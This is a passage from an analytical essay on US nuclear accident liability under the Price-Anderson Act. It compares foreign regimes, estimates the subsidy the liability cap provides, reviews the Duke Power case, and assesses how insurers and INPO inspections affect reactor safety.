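Arceneaux and colleagues give a figure of more than $200 billion for Fukushima, but this includes replacing the power from idled reactors and damage to reputations. The $90 billion figure is a fairer comparison, though even that is probably too high for the United States. TEPCO paid each evacuee ¥100,000 a month for mental distress, whereas American courts have generally rejected claims under the Act for distress without physical injury. A similar accident in America might therefore create less legal liability while doing just as much harm.

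Removing a liability cap does not by itself provide the money to compensate victims. TEPCO had unlimited liability but could not pay every claim from its own assets, so Japanese victims relied on the government, as American victims would for damage above the cap. The Japanese victims were still in a better legal position, because TEPCO owed them the full amount and the government had to decide how to help it pay. American victims would have no legal claim to anything above the cap and would have to persuade Congress to fund the rest. The drawback for TEPCO is a debt that it may need decades to pay off and that would have been much smaller under a cap at the American level.

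### Germany and India

Germany also made its operators liable without limit, but it required far more financial security than Japan did. Each operator had to show that it could pay €2.5 billion, or about $2.8 billion. Insurance supplied roughly the first tenth, and the companies that owned the plants promised to cover the rest for one another. Arceneaux and colleagues found that, among the countries that set aside the most private money, only Germany had an arrangement like the American secondary layer. German operators never had to use it, and the country's last three reactors closed in April 2023.

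The German security was more than twice Japan's but would still have covered only about 3 percent of the public's losses at Fukushima. The American pool, at $13.4 billion in 2020, was larger than the next ten countries' funds combined. This comparison slightly overstates the American system's advantage, because it counts only money operators had arranged in advance. A German operator, unlike an American one, would have still owed damages after its €2.5 billion ran out. The German case also shows that a legislature can require operators to pool their losses without capping what the responsible operator owes.

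India's 2010 nuclear liability law capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, then a little over $300 million. It also let the operator recover money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. This provision appealed to Indians who remembered the 1984 gas leak at an American company's pesticide plant in Bhopal. It also gave suppliers an incentive to be careful, which the Price-Anderson Act weakens.

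Foreign suppliers disliked India's liability law, which gave operators an automatic claim against suppliers of defective equipment. The New Indian Express editorial *UPA should not dilute nuclear liability law* (2011) complained that the United States was unwilling to let its companies bear the cost of an accident, and described France and Russia as less rigid. Russia kept building reactors in India, but American and French companies negotiated for years and had not started one by the time Parliament replaced the law in December 2025. The new law still caps the operator's liability but drops the automatic claim. An operator can now recover from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or if someone caused the accident deliberately.

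The liability law was one of several obstacles. Imported reactors were expensive, and Westinghouse, a likely American supplier, went bankrupt in 2017 for unrelated reasons. Still, the episode suggests that suppliers with other customers will avoid a country that makes them liable for even a modest share of the damage. The sum at stake under the Indian law was tiny compared with the cost of the Fukushima accident, though suppliers also worried that victims might sue them for uncapped damages under other Indian laws.

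### The 2026 dispute over Japanese lenders

Some foreign investors are uneasy about the American system too. In March 2026 President Trump and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, announced that GE Vernova and Hitachi would build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. The reactors would cost up to $40 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump, Takaichi Unveil $40 Billion US Nuclear Project* (2026). Japan would provide funding as part of its promise to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs.

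By July the plan had stalled. The Financial Times reported on July 23 that Japanese officials feared their lenders might be liable for a meltdown in the United States. Its four unnamed sources said the US Commerce Department had orally assured Japan that the state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation and other institutions would owe nothing. Putting this promise into legal terms could take months or years, according to the article's opening, as reprinted in nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026).

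The Commerce Department disagreed that there was a problem. It told the newspaper that the project's structure left Japan with no liability, and an official said that three of its lawyers had explained this to the Japanese in a written presentation that month. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Japan still wanted a legally binding assurance before anyone asked it for money. The magazine attributes the dispute to Japanese law making the operator solely liable, while American law can hold other parties liable. That explanation is convincing, although the magazine wrongly dates the Japanese rule to the aftermath of Fukushima.

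The American officials have a good legal case that a mere lender would face little risk. If a court held the lenders liable, the site's insurance would cover them too, and their share would count toward the cap. These reactors would also be large enough to belong to the secondary layer. Both countries have joined a convention that reserves lawsuits over a nuclear accident for the courts of the country where it happens.

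The Japanese institutions would face more risk if they owned a share of the plants, because they might have to help pay retrospective premiums for accidents at other companies' reactors. They might also face claims like those in the Rocky Flats case. In 2015 a federal appeals court allowed the neighbors there to sue under ordinary state law when the damage fell short of what the Act calls a "nuclear incident", and the insurers have warned that the cap might not apply to such claims.

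The terms of the investment give Japan little reason to accept even a small risk. *担心被“追责” 日本对美核电投资陷僵局* (郭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, puts the American share of the profits at 90 percent. Japanese officials had also seen the costs of an accident spread to the responsible company's shareholders and competitors, electricity customers and the Treasury, even though their law made that company alone liable. American lawyers can show them what the Act provides, but cannot point to an accident after which operators paid into the secondary layer.

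## Is the liability cap a subsidy, and what did the public get for it?

No American reactor accident has done enough damage to reach the liability cap, so the cap has not yet reduced any victim's compensation. In a 1992 letter to the policy magazine *Regulation*, Benjamin Zycher argued that the cap was therefore not an actual subsidy. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in the same magazine in 2002 that if the government paid for his car insurance, he would be better off whether or not he crashed. Heyes has the better argument, because a company that does not have to insure against the worst accidents benefits every year, and the public carries the risk instead.

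### How to measure the subsidy

Economists usually measure the subsidy as the average yearly damage above the cap. Suppose a reactor can have only one kind of accident, with a yearly chance p and damage D, and the cap is C. If D is greater than C, the subsidy per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) is

S = p × (D − C).

With a chance of 1 in 100,000, damage of $100 billion and today's cap of $16.3 billion, the subsidy is $83.7 billion ÷ 100,000, or $837,000. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so this comes to about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. These inputs are only illustrative, and the answer depends heavily on them:

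| Yearly chance | Damage | Cap | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $16.3 billion | $837,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 billion | $16.3 billion | $8.4 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $16.3 billion | $84,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 billion | $16.3 billion | $337,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $200 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 billion | $560 million | $994,000 |
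| 1 in 100,000 | $15 billion | $16.3 billion | nothing |

A tenfold error in the probability of an accident causes a tenfold error in the estimated subsidy. Doubling the damage from $50 billion to $100 billion multiplies the subsidy by about two and a half, because liability up to the cap covers a smaller share of the larger loss. The size of the cap matters much less when the accident is enormous, and returning to the 1957 limit of $560 million would then raise the subsidy by only 19 percent.

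The formula gives a subsidy of about $290,000 a year for the worst case modeled at Fermi 2, a $57 billion accident with a yearly chance of roughly one in 140,000. The worst case modeled at Nine Mile Point was well below the cap, so on that model the cap provides no subsidy.

A real reactor could have accidents of many sizes. If f(q) is the yearly probability density of an accident that does damage q, the subsidy is

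S = ∫ (q − C) f(q) dq, for all q above C.

This adds up the damage above the cap from every possible accident, weighted by its probability. Large accidents are too rare for anyone to observe f directly, so researchers have to infer it.

### Estimates from $600,000 to $60 million

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, inferred it from insurance prices. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), reported a correction to that work, which they had first published in 1998. A third estimate, based on engineering studies, appears in the Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of a 2008 study of nuclear power. Their results differ by as much as a factor of 100:

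| Estimate | Approximate cap | Subsidy per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell | $7 billion | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | $10 billion | $600,000 |

Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to two figures, the price operators paid for the first $160 million of insurance and an NRC estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. The curve's shape allows for many small losses and a few enormous ones. They calculated the subsidy from the part of the curve beyond the cap.

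Heyes and Liston-Heyes found that the earlier researchers had misread the insurance policies. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that insurers paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage. In fact, insurers pay the first $160 million of any accident, however large. With q in millions of dollars, the corrected curve had to satisfy two conditions:

∫ q f(q) dq (from 1 to 160) + 160 × ∫ f(q) dq (above 160) = 0.28

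∫ f(q) dq (above 10,000) = 0.0000008

The first condition sets the insurers' average payout at $280,000 a year. The second sets the yearly chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion at eight in ten million. The correction reduced the estimates by a factor of four to ten.

Even the corrected figures look too high. If the $2.3 million came from accidents costing more than $10 billion, those accidents would have to exceed the cap by trillions of dollars on average. Otherwise, accidents costing between $7 billion and $10 billion would have to happen at least once every couple of thousand reactor-years, or about once every 20 years in a fleet of 100 reactors.

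The same researchers' results for Canada, where the cap was C$75 million, are also odd. When they assumed a worst-case accident of C$10 billion, making it ten times as likely raised their subsidy estimate only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million, whereas the simple formula would have raised it tenfold. The estimates therefore seem to depend more on how the researchers fitted the curve than on how likely a catastrophe is.

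In *Regulation*, Heyes himself later called both sets of estimates unreliable at best, because they assume that insurers know the true odds of an accident and set premiums accordingly. He thought no insurer knew them. His own guess was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, but this range is hard to believe too. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, 30 cents would be about $2.4 billion a year, which implies two or three $100 billion accidents every year in a fleet the size of America's. Even half a cent implies one about every 22 years.

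The Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy without using insurance prices. Its analysts took the probability of deadly accidents from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia. They estimated injuries and property damage from an Energy Department model of a release near Philadelphia, and valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. They put the subsidy at less than 1 percent of the lifetime average cost of power from a new plant.

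The analysts' published arithmetic is wrong. A $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years would cost an average of $15,000 a year, not $600,000. To get $600,000, the accident would have to happen about once every 800,000 years. But the analysts also calculated that a subsidy of $6 million would add only about 1 percent to the cost of power. Unless catastrophes are far more likely than engineers think, the subsidy from the cap is small relative to the price of nuclear electricity.

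### What victims lose because of the cap

The formula measures damage that victims might not be able to collect, but much of that damage would also go unpaid without a cap. Geoffrey Rothwell, who helped produce the $60 million estimate, later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy" to the industry. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes his reasoning that firms in other hazardous businesses buy what insurance they can and go bankrupt if the damage exceeds what they are worth. Whipple and Okrent (1978) surveyed other large technologies for the same hidden limit on what victims could recover.

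Suppose a company owns one reactor and $10 billion in other assets, and the reactor has a $100 billion accident. Without the Act, if the company still carried $500 million of insurance, victims would collect $10.5 billion. Under the Act they would collect $16.3 billion, which supports Rothwell's argument in this case.

But Congress could have kept the pool and removed the cap for the company whose reactor failed. Victims would then collect the $16.3 billion plus whatever the company had left, or about $26 billion. The cap itself therefore costs them almost $10 billion. If the annual chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000, that loss averages about $98,000 a year, far less than the $837,000 from the formula.

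The company may not save money under the Act, because it also has to contribute when any of the other 94 reactors in the pool has an accident. If each reactor has the same chance of a $100 billion accident, these contributions cost the company about $156,000 a year on average. A company with one reactor would save money only if it were worth more than about $15.8 billion. A company worth less might still prefer the Act, since it replaces a slight risk of ruin with a bill the company can afford. Suppliers get the best deal because they have the same protection and pay nothing into the pool.

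### Duke Power and the exchange with the public

In 1973 an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants sued to have the cap declared unconstitutional. Duke Power was building the plants, each with two reactors, outside Charlotte, North Carolina. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the trial judge, McMillan (1977), wrote that about 1.5 million people lived within fifty miles of each plant. He toured one of the plants and praised Duke's competence and discipline, but he struck down the cap.

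He thought the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the damage an accident could do, and that it encouraged irresponsibility. He also thought victims received nothing in exchange for it, since courts would probably have held operators strictly liable even if they had not waived their legal defenses. In his view, the cap made the people injured in an accident pay for a benefit that the whole country enjoyed.

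McMillan estimated a 2 percent chance that one of the four reactors would have a major accident during its life. If each ran for 40 years, that would be about 1 in 8,000 per reactor-year, more than 100 times the official estimate for a catastrophe. Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) called his legal reasoning fuzzy, partly because he had confused the rules on due process with those on taking private property. It suggested the better argument that Congress should have spread the cost of an accident across the nation.

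The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1978. Six justices held that the cap was constitutional. The other three thought the courts should not have heard the case, and one of them, Justice Stevens, complained that the majority was giving an advisory opinion.

Chief Justice Burger, writing for six justices, treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts uphold unless it is arbitrary and irrational. He conceded that any dollar limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but thought $560 million was acceptable because a larger accident was very unlikely and Congress had promised to take whatever action was necessary if one happened. To the objection that the cap encouraged irresponsibility, he answered that licensing was as strict as before and that an accident could still bankrupt the operator.

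Burger also thought victims had received a fair exchange. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could pay only about $200 million in damages before becoming insolvent. Adding the $140 million of insurance then available gives $340 million, about 60 percent of what the Act guaranteed. After a major release, victims would not have to prove fault, and an operator could not escape liability by blaming an act of God or a saboteur, as it might have under ordinary strict liability. A court would also divide the money fairly, whereas in ordinary litigation the first people to win might take everything.

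The plaintiffs objected that this was not an exchange, because without the Act there would have been no reactors to endanger them. The majority replied that the plaintiffs had only ever had a right to sue for harm from nuclear power, not a right to be free of it, and that Congress had given them a reasonable substitute for the right to sue.

The justices compared the Act with ordinary lawsuits, and their conclusion is convincing on that comparison. They refused to compare it with other ways of spreading the risk because they considered those alternatives irrelevant to whether Congress had acted rationally, so their decision does not show that the public got the best available deal. People living near nuclear plants could not easily protect themselves. The plaintiffs' insurance expert testified that homeowners could not buy cover for a nuclear catastrophe because the nuclear industry had used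 up the insurers' capacity.

Burger's faith in Congress also deserves some skepticism. He cited the relief that Congress voted for victims of a 1947 fertilizer explosion in Texas City, but Congress did not pass that law until 1955. It acted faster after the Teton Dam collapsed in Idaho in 1976, authorizing full compensation that year. Victims of a nuclear accident might also be able to sue the federal government for taking their property. The justices left that question open, and no accident has tested it.

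### Would anyone have built reactors without the cap?

McMillan found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish or run its plants without the Act. The plaintiffs needed to prove this to show that the Act was harming them, and Duke and the government also relied on the need for a cap to defend it as rational. So the case was not a very good test of whether the industry could have managed without a cap.

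Much of the evidence came from industry witnesses at congressional hearings. In 1956 and 1957, utilities and reactor makers refused to go ahead without a limit on liability. By 1975 the large companies were less certain, but small parts makers, architects and engineers still said they would participate only if it remained. Suppliers were asking Duke for the right to cancel contracts if Congress let the Act lapse.

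William Lee, Duke's executive vice president, testified that he would recommend building the plants even without the Act. But he said several firms had told him they would not supply the plants without it, and he would have to see how many suppliers dropped out before deciding.

Later witnesses often spoke with more certainty. In 1994 an executive at New Brunswick Power said that Canada's cap had been a prerequisite for building the Point Lepreau reactor. Vice President Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants if Congress did not renew the Act. In the NRC's 1998 report to Congress, consultants accepted similar testimony and credited the Act with bringing companies into the industry at "negligible cost to the public". The Congressional Research Service also says the limits were crucial in getting the industry started.

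All these companies stood to gain from the cap, and they sometimes exaggerated their warnings. In 1956, for example, the industry assured the AEC that a delay in passing the Act would not hold up its projects. Congress could also have had the government keep building reactors. The Supreme Court dismissed that possibility as speculation, which may be right as a matter of law, but it leaves open whether Congress would have done so.

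Japan is a stronger counterexample. Its operators built a large fleet of reactors despite unlimited liability. But Japanese law also protected suppliers from lawsuits and promised government help after a disaster. American law lets victims sue suppliers, so suppliers rely on the cap to protect them from damages beyond the available insurance.

Suppose a company would make a $200,000 profit on a pump but face a one-in-a-million chance of losing its entire $1 billion business because of it. The average loss is only $1,000, but the directors might still refuse the order. Such caution may explain how a subsidy worth less than 1 percent of the cost of power could decide whether anyone built a plant. There is good evidence that many suppliers would have stayed away without some protection, but much weaker evidence that operators needed a cap on their own liability.

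### Is the subsidy still justified?

Congress wrote the Act to help a new industry, and Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) criticizes the Act for turning that help into a permanent subsidy. Heyes similarly says in *Regulation* that the protection made sense in the 1950s and 1960s, but that reactors are no longer a young technology. He argues that even if Cheney was right that nobody would invest without the protection, that would not show the investment was worth making.

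Critics also argue, correctly, that the cap distorts the energy market by making nuclear power look cheaper than it is, but other fuels have hidden costs too. In most of their Canadian scenarios, Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the average accident damage at less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. They cite a study that put the environmental cost of coal plants in Ontario at 3.5 cents, even with equipment to clean the exhaust. The Congressional Budget Office suggested that subsidies like the cap could be seen as a reward for producing no carbon dioxide, but considered a charge on emissions more efficient.

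A less familiar defense of the cap, from a former White House economist quoted in Econlib (2016), is that full compensation would encourage too many people and businesses to locate near reactors, which would make an accident more costly. This argument might justify paying victims less than their full losses, but it does not justify charging operators less, since the government could collect the difference from them.

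Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, notes that the guaranteed fund is worth less than it appears because operators would pay their premiums over about six years. At 5 percent interest, $158 million paid that way is worth about $132 million on the day of the accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists found that operators could buy far more insurance for their own plants and lost business than the industry said was available for damage to others. Insurers may have good reasons for this difference, since a plant's value is known and the size of public claims is not, but it suggests that the primary layer could be larger.

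If a government wants more nuclear power, Heyes would prefer that it give the industry cash. A fixed payment would help operators just as much without reducing what they stand to lose from an accident.

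## Did the Act make reactor operators more careful?

The payments that operators owe under the Act give each of them very little reason to prevent a catastrophe. They have much stronger reasons to prevent one, because an accident could destroy the value of the plant, stop its electricity sales and turn the public against every reactor in the country. Insurers and other operators also inspect each plant. The operators' inspections probably made reactors safer, but their effect is hard to separate from that of federal regulation.

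### What an operator saves by preventing an accident

Economists usually treat care as something a firm buys. Suppose a firm spends x a year on precautions, and the yearly chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The accident would do harm H, and victims could collect at most L from the firm. If the firm considers only its own finances, it will choose x to minimize

x + p(x) · min(H, L),

where min(H, L) is the smaller of the two amounts. Society would want it to minimize

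x + p(x) · H.

If a firm can be made to pay for all the harm from an accident, it has reason to spend as much on care as the public would want. If the harm, H, is larger than the most the firm can be made to pay, L, the firm spends too little. It stops when another dollar of care would cut its expected liability by exactly one dollar, even though that dollar would save the public H/L dollars. An operator can owe at most $165.9 million per reactor in retrospective premiums, so if an accident would do $100 billion of damage, the operator would stop when another dollar of care could still save the public about $600.

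Now suppose that a precaution costing $20 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident at one reactor by 1 in 2,000. The worst modeled accidents are far less likely than that to begin with, so few real precautions could do so much, but the round numbers make the gaps easy to see:

| Who would bear the loss | Loss from one accident | Average yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Society, for all public damage | $100 billion | $50 million |
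| Insurers and all operators, under the Act | $16.3 billion | about $8 million |
| The site's liability insurers | $500 million | $250,000 |
| The operator, in its own retrospective premium | $165.9 million | about $83,000 |

The precaution would benefit society more than it costs. But the insurers and operators would not take it just to reduce their payments under the Act, even if they acted as one company. The operator deciding whether to take it would save less than half a percent of the cost.

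Legal Planet argues that this pooling gives operators no incentive to consider the financial cost of hazards specific to their plants or locations. That is nearly true of the retrospective premium, but the argument leaves out what an operator would lose on site in an accident.

If a meltdown cost the operator $10 billion in a ruined reactor, cleanup and lost sales, preventing the $100 billion accident would save it another $5 million a year. That is 60 times the saving in premiums but only a quarter of the precaution's cost. However, a reactor can melt without doing much harm to the public, as at Three Mile Island. If only one meltdown in five did $100 billion of public damage, and the precaution worked equally well against all meltdowns, it would cut the yearly chance of a meltdown by 1 in 400 and save the operator $25 million a year. Even if property insurance paid $1.06 billion of the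 loss, the operator would save about $22 million a year, so it would have a good financial reason to take the precaution.

On-site losses motivate only an operator with enough to lose. A company worth $2 billion would save at most $5 million a year, because it can't lose more than it is worth, whether to its own cleanup or to the public's claims. On-site losses also give an operator no reason to limit the harm a meltdown does to the public. If the $20 million bought a filter to trap radioactive material leaving a wrecked reactor, the filter wouldn't reduce the damage to the reactor itself, and the operator would save at most $83,000 a year. Choosing a remote site or planning a better evacuation wouldn't reduce that damage either. Self-interest can therefore lead an operator to prevent meltdowns without giving it much reason to consider how many people live nearby.

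Heyes wrote in *Regulation* that the Act had largely removed liability for off-site damage from individual operators. He was right, but removing the cap would restore only a limited incentive. An operator worth $15 billion that lost $10 billion on site would have only $5 billion left for victims to claim. Under unlimited liability, the precaution would save it $2.5 million a year in damages instead of $83,000, but that is still only half of what it would save on site by preventing the same accident.

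### How the liability insurers rate and inspect plants

An insurer can restore some of the missing incentive by charging careful operators less. If it covers losses up to C and can observe an operator's level of care, x, it can charge a premium of p(x) · C. The operator then pays a lower premium each year if it reduces p, even if it could never have paid C itself. If the insurer cannot observe x, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same, and the cover creates moral hazard.

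American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells the primary layer, charges different prices for different plants. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, its underwriters still look at the same reactor features as the first pools did. They also compare each reactor's operating history, including radioactive releases and its record with regulators, with that of every other insured reactor, and raise or lower the premium accordingly. Size and location usually matter most, and an operator can do little about either once it has built the plant. The underwriters still rely mainly on judgment.

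Savings on premiums are too small to pay for expensive precautions. The NRC puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, so even free insurance would save an operator only about a twentieth of the cost of the $20 million precaution. Other charges did not depend on how careful an operator was. In 2019 operators paid a flat $67,000 per reactor for cover against workers' radiation claims and a flat $30,000 toward running the secondary layer.

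ANI also refunds part of the premiums under its Industry Credit Rating Plan. It puts about 75 percent of each premium into a reserve that it can use only for claims and the cost of handling them. Ten years later, it returns a share that depends on the whole industry's claims. In 2018 operators and other policyholders got back $53 million, or 92 percent of the reserve premiums they paid in 2008. They got back only about 22 percent of their 1989 reserve premiums. The average from 1957 to 2008 was 62 percent.

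The refunds make insurance cheaper and give the industry a shared interest in avoiding claims, but they do little to reward any one operator for preventing them. Policyholders paid about $113 million in premiums in 2017. If ANI divides refunds in proportion to premiums, an operator paying $1.1 million would get back only about $10,000 more if it prevented a $1 million claim, and the other policyholders would share the remaining $990,000.

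ANI's inspections may do more than its premiums to make operators careful. In the insurance broker WTW's podcast *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), ANI engineer Seth Breitmaier said ANI aims to make claims less likely and to make sure it can defend itself against those that arise. Its inspectors check fire protection, emergency response, groundwater monitoring, radioactive waste, shipping, contamination control and how plants measure workers' radiation doses. Unresolved hazards can lower a plant's engineering rating and raise its premium, or even make the plant uninsurable. Valuable property nearby, such as a data center, can also raise the premium because an accident could then do more damage.

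These priorities reflect the claims that ANI receives. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in Reducing Occupational Radiation Exposure* (1980) explains that the pools were formed with major accidents in mind but increasingly expected to lose money on workers' claims about routine exposure. Inspections meant to limit these claims can protect workers. They can also lead a plant to keep better records of workers' doses, which helps ANI win lawsuits but doesn't make a meltdown less likely. A $100 billion accident would cost ANI no more than a $500 million one, so the insurer has little financial reason to care about the difference.

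ANI's greatest power is probably that it can refuse cover, since every commercial operator relies on its policies to meet the NRC's requirement for primary insurance. But it is a small organization and depends partly on other inspectors. Breitmaier said its engineers follow the NRC's assessment of whether a new plant is ready to operate, and study reports from the industry's own inspectors when they can. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes the insurer's visits as a supplement to both.

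### The operators' own insurer and inspectors

Operators buy the $1.06 billion of property insurance the NRC requires from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its customers and the only company that sells this coverage. Because a large loss at one plant would cost the other members money, they have a reason to want that plant run well. Captive International's *Nuclear power mutuals ratings affirmed* reports that NEIL can charge members up to ten times their annual premium if it needs more money, though it has never done so. NEIL requires members to have a good credit rating or post collateral, and it employs nuclear engineers to help prevent losses.

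NEIL also insures some damage to the public. In 2019 it carried 27 percent of the exposure on each ANI liability policy, or about $122 million of the $450 million then available per site. So the operators shared one another's losses in the primary layer as well as the secondary one.

According to Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an operator must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to join NEIL. The industry set up INPO in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and spread good practice. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but an operator needs property insurance to keep its license, and only NEIL sells it.

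INPO's inspection teams include experienced people on loan from other plants, who know where problems are likely to be. They give each plant a numerical grade and discuss their findings with its chief executive. Ellis, who once ran INPO, lists confidentiality, tough language, pressure from other companies and insurance rates among the reasons it works. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits private criticism and the involvement of chief executives, rather than fines or public embarrassment. Secrecy makes it easier for plant staff to admit mistakes, but outsiders have difficulty judging INPO's work as a result.

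The main outside study, Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), found INPO very effective. Rees describes how INPO once broke its usual silence about a badly run company, Philadelphia Electric. After the managers ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the company's board and the NRC, and both the chief executive and the chief operating officer lost their jobs. But the NRC had already shut down the company's Peach Bottom plant in 1987 after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, so INPO put pressure on a company that badly needed the regulator's permission to restart.

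Devanney, a blogger who supports nuclear power, credits the Price-Anderson Act with the creation of INPO. He says Three Mile Island made operators realize that they were one another's insurers, so they set up their own inspectorate. If he is right, the Act did far more for safety than the $83,000 in the worked example suggests.

The sums involved make this hard to believe. In 1979 an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, and none had to pay for Three Mile Island. Operators had a much larger worry. Rees took his title from a speech in which Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, interpret this as a fear that another accident could end the whole industry. After Fukushima, several European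 countries decided to give up nuclear power.

A year-long shutdown could cost a reactor's owner more in lost sales than the Act would. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sold 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year at 3 cents each, its owner would lose about $237 million in revenue, more than today's maximum retrospective premium and nearly 50 times the premium in 1979. Operators abroad also formed a peer-review body in 1989, after Chernobyl, although most of their countries had nothing like the American secondary layer. The larger premiums that Congress introduced in 1988 may have given American operators another reason to watch one another, but they came nine years after INPO.

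### Did the inspections make reactors safer?

Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. This is encouraging, but accidents are too rare for the record to show exactly how safe the reactors are. If each reactor had a 1 in 400 chance of a meltdown per year, we would expect at least ten in that time, so the true risk must have been well below that. But the probability of seeing none would be about 37 percent if the yearly chance were 1 in 4,000 and 82 percent if it were 1 in 20,000, so the record is consistent with either.

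Researchers often look instead at the capacity factor, which is the electricity a plant produces as a share of what it could produce at full power all year. Nuclear fuel is cheap, so operators usually run a reactor whenever they can, and a low capacity factor suggests frequent breakdowns or long repairs. Taylor and Wolak report that the American average rose from less than 50 percent in the early 1970s to almost 91 percent in 2010. They consider INPO a major factor in the industry's gains in safety and reliability.

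INPO probably helped, but capacity factors are weak evidence of how much. They had started to rise before it existed, and a year after Three Mile Island they had reached about 60 percent. They also measure reliability, which is not quite the same as safety, since a company can keep its reactor running longer by putting off an inspection. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The damage had built up over years while both the NRC and INPO were inspecting the plant.

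Operators also had a commercial reason to improve. At 3 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $720,000 for each day at full power. The $20 million precaution would pay for itself if it prevented four weeks of breakdowns a year, even if it never prevented an accident. Raising the capacity factor from 60 to 90 percent would bring in about $79 million more a year. Taylor and Wolak point out that regulated electricity prices used to limit how much an operator could gain by taking risks. They worry that changes in the industry since then have increased the conflict between safety and profit.

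Federal regulation is the other major rival explanation. When Taylor and Wolak wrote, the NRC had about 4,000 employees and a budget of $1 billion a year. Its inspectors could order repairs or close a plant, and it tightened many of its rules after Three Mile Island. ANI's annual premiums came to about a tenth of the NRC's budget, and most of that money went into the reserve for claims. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel 2023) describes a partnership among the government, insurers and power companies. Because all three were involved at every large American reactor, researchers have no uninsured or unregulated group to compare those reactors with.

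*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) makes the best case for the insurers' skill, citing two pieces of evidence. The first is that ANI's engineering ratings tend to agree with the NRC's reports and with a usually private INPO safety index. This suggests that the ratings reflect something real about the plants. But ANI uses regulatory performance in its ratings and reads INPO's reports when it can, so some agreement is inevitable. The agreement does not show that ANI's inspectors found problems the NRC and INPO had missed.

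Trout also cites a 1981 study that used insurance prices to infer that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. The insurers seem to have been less complacent than the government's experts, but one American reactor had already melted by 1981, which gave them a clear reason to expect damage. They may also have charged extra because they were unsure of the risk. ANI later refunded half of the liability premiums it collected in 1981, so if the study counted the full price, it may have overstated the risk that insurers expected.

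### When insurers make good regulators

Scholars disagree about whether insurers in general reduce harm. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the insurance law experts Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued that they often do not. Monitoring customers is expensive, and past claims may be a poor guide to future ones. An insurer that pays for safety research or writes a good safety code also helps competitors who paid nothing. If it is too strict, customers can leave for a rival, and if it gives bad advice, someone may sue it. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have helped customers avoid liability through superficial compliance or by hiding information instead of preventing harm.

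Several of these problems hardly arise in nuclear insurance. ANI has no competitor for the primary layer, and operators cannot respond to a harsh inspection by going without cover. Abraham and Schwarcz are also less doubtful about mutuals such as NEIL, whose owners pay for accidents and benefit from preventing them. But their worry that insurers may try to reduce liability instead of harm does apply to ANI, whose inspectors openly try to make claims easier to defend against.

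Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, tries to explain in a 2025 article why insurance reduces harm in some industries and not others. If firms would take the right amount of care without insurance, he argues, having it could only make them more careless. Insurers can help only where firms would otherwise take too little care. Firms may do so because they are judgment-proof, overconfident or expecting a government rescue, or they may neglect safety research because rivals would share the benefits. The insurer must then reduce harm, through inspections, prices, research or refusing bad customers, by more than the moral hazard from its own cover increases it. Trout calls this a "net regulatory effect".

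He expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Customers can stop buying a dangerous power tool, but people living downwind of a reactor have no such influence over its operator. He also prefers a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, because it can pay for research without helping competitors and can be strict without losing business. Car insurance shows the advantage of having a few large organizations involved, since the major American insurers jointly fund a crash-testing institute that millions of drivers could never have organized.

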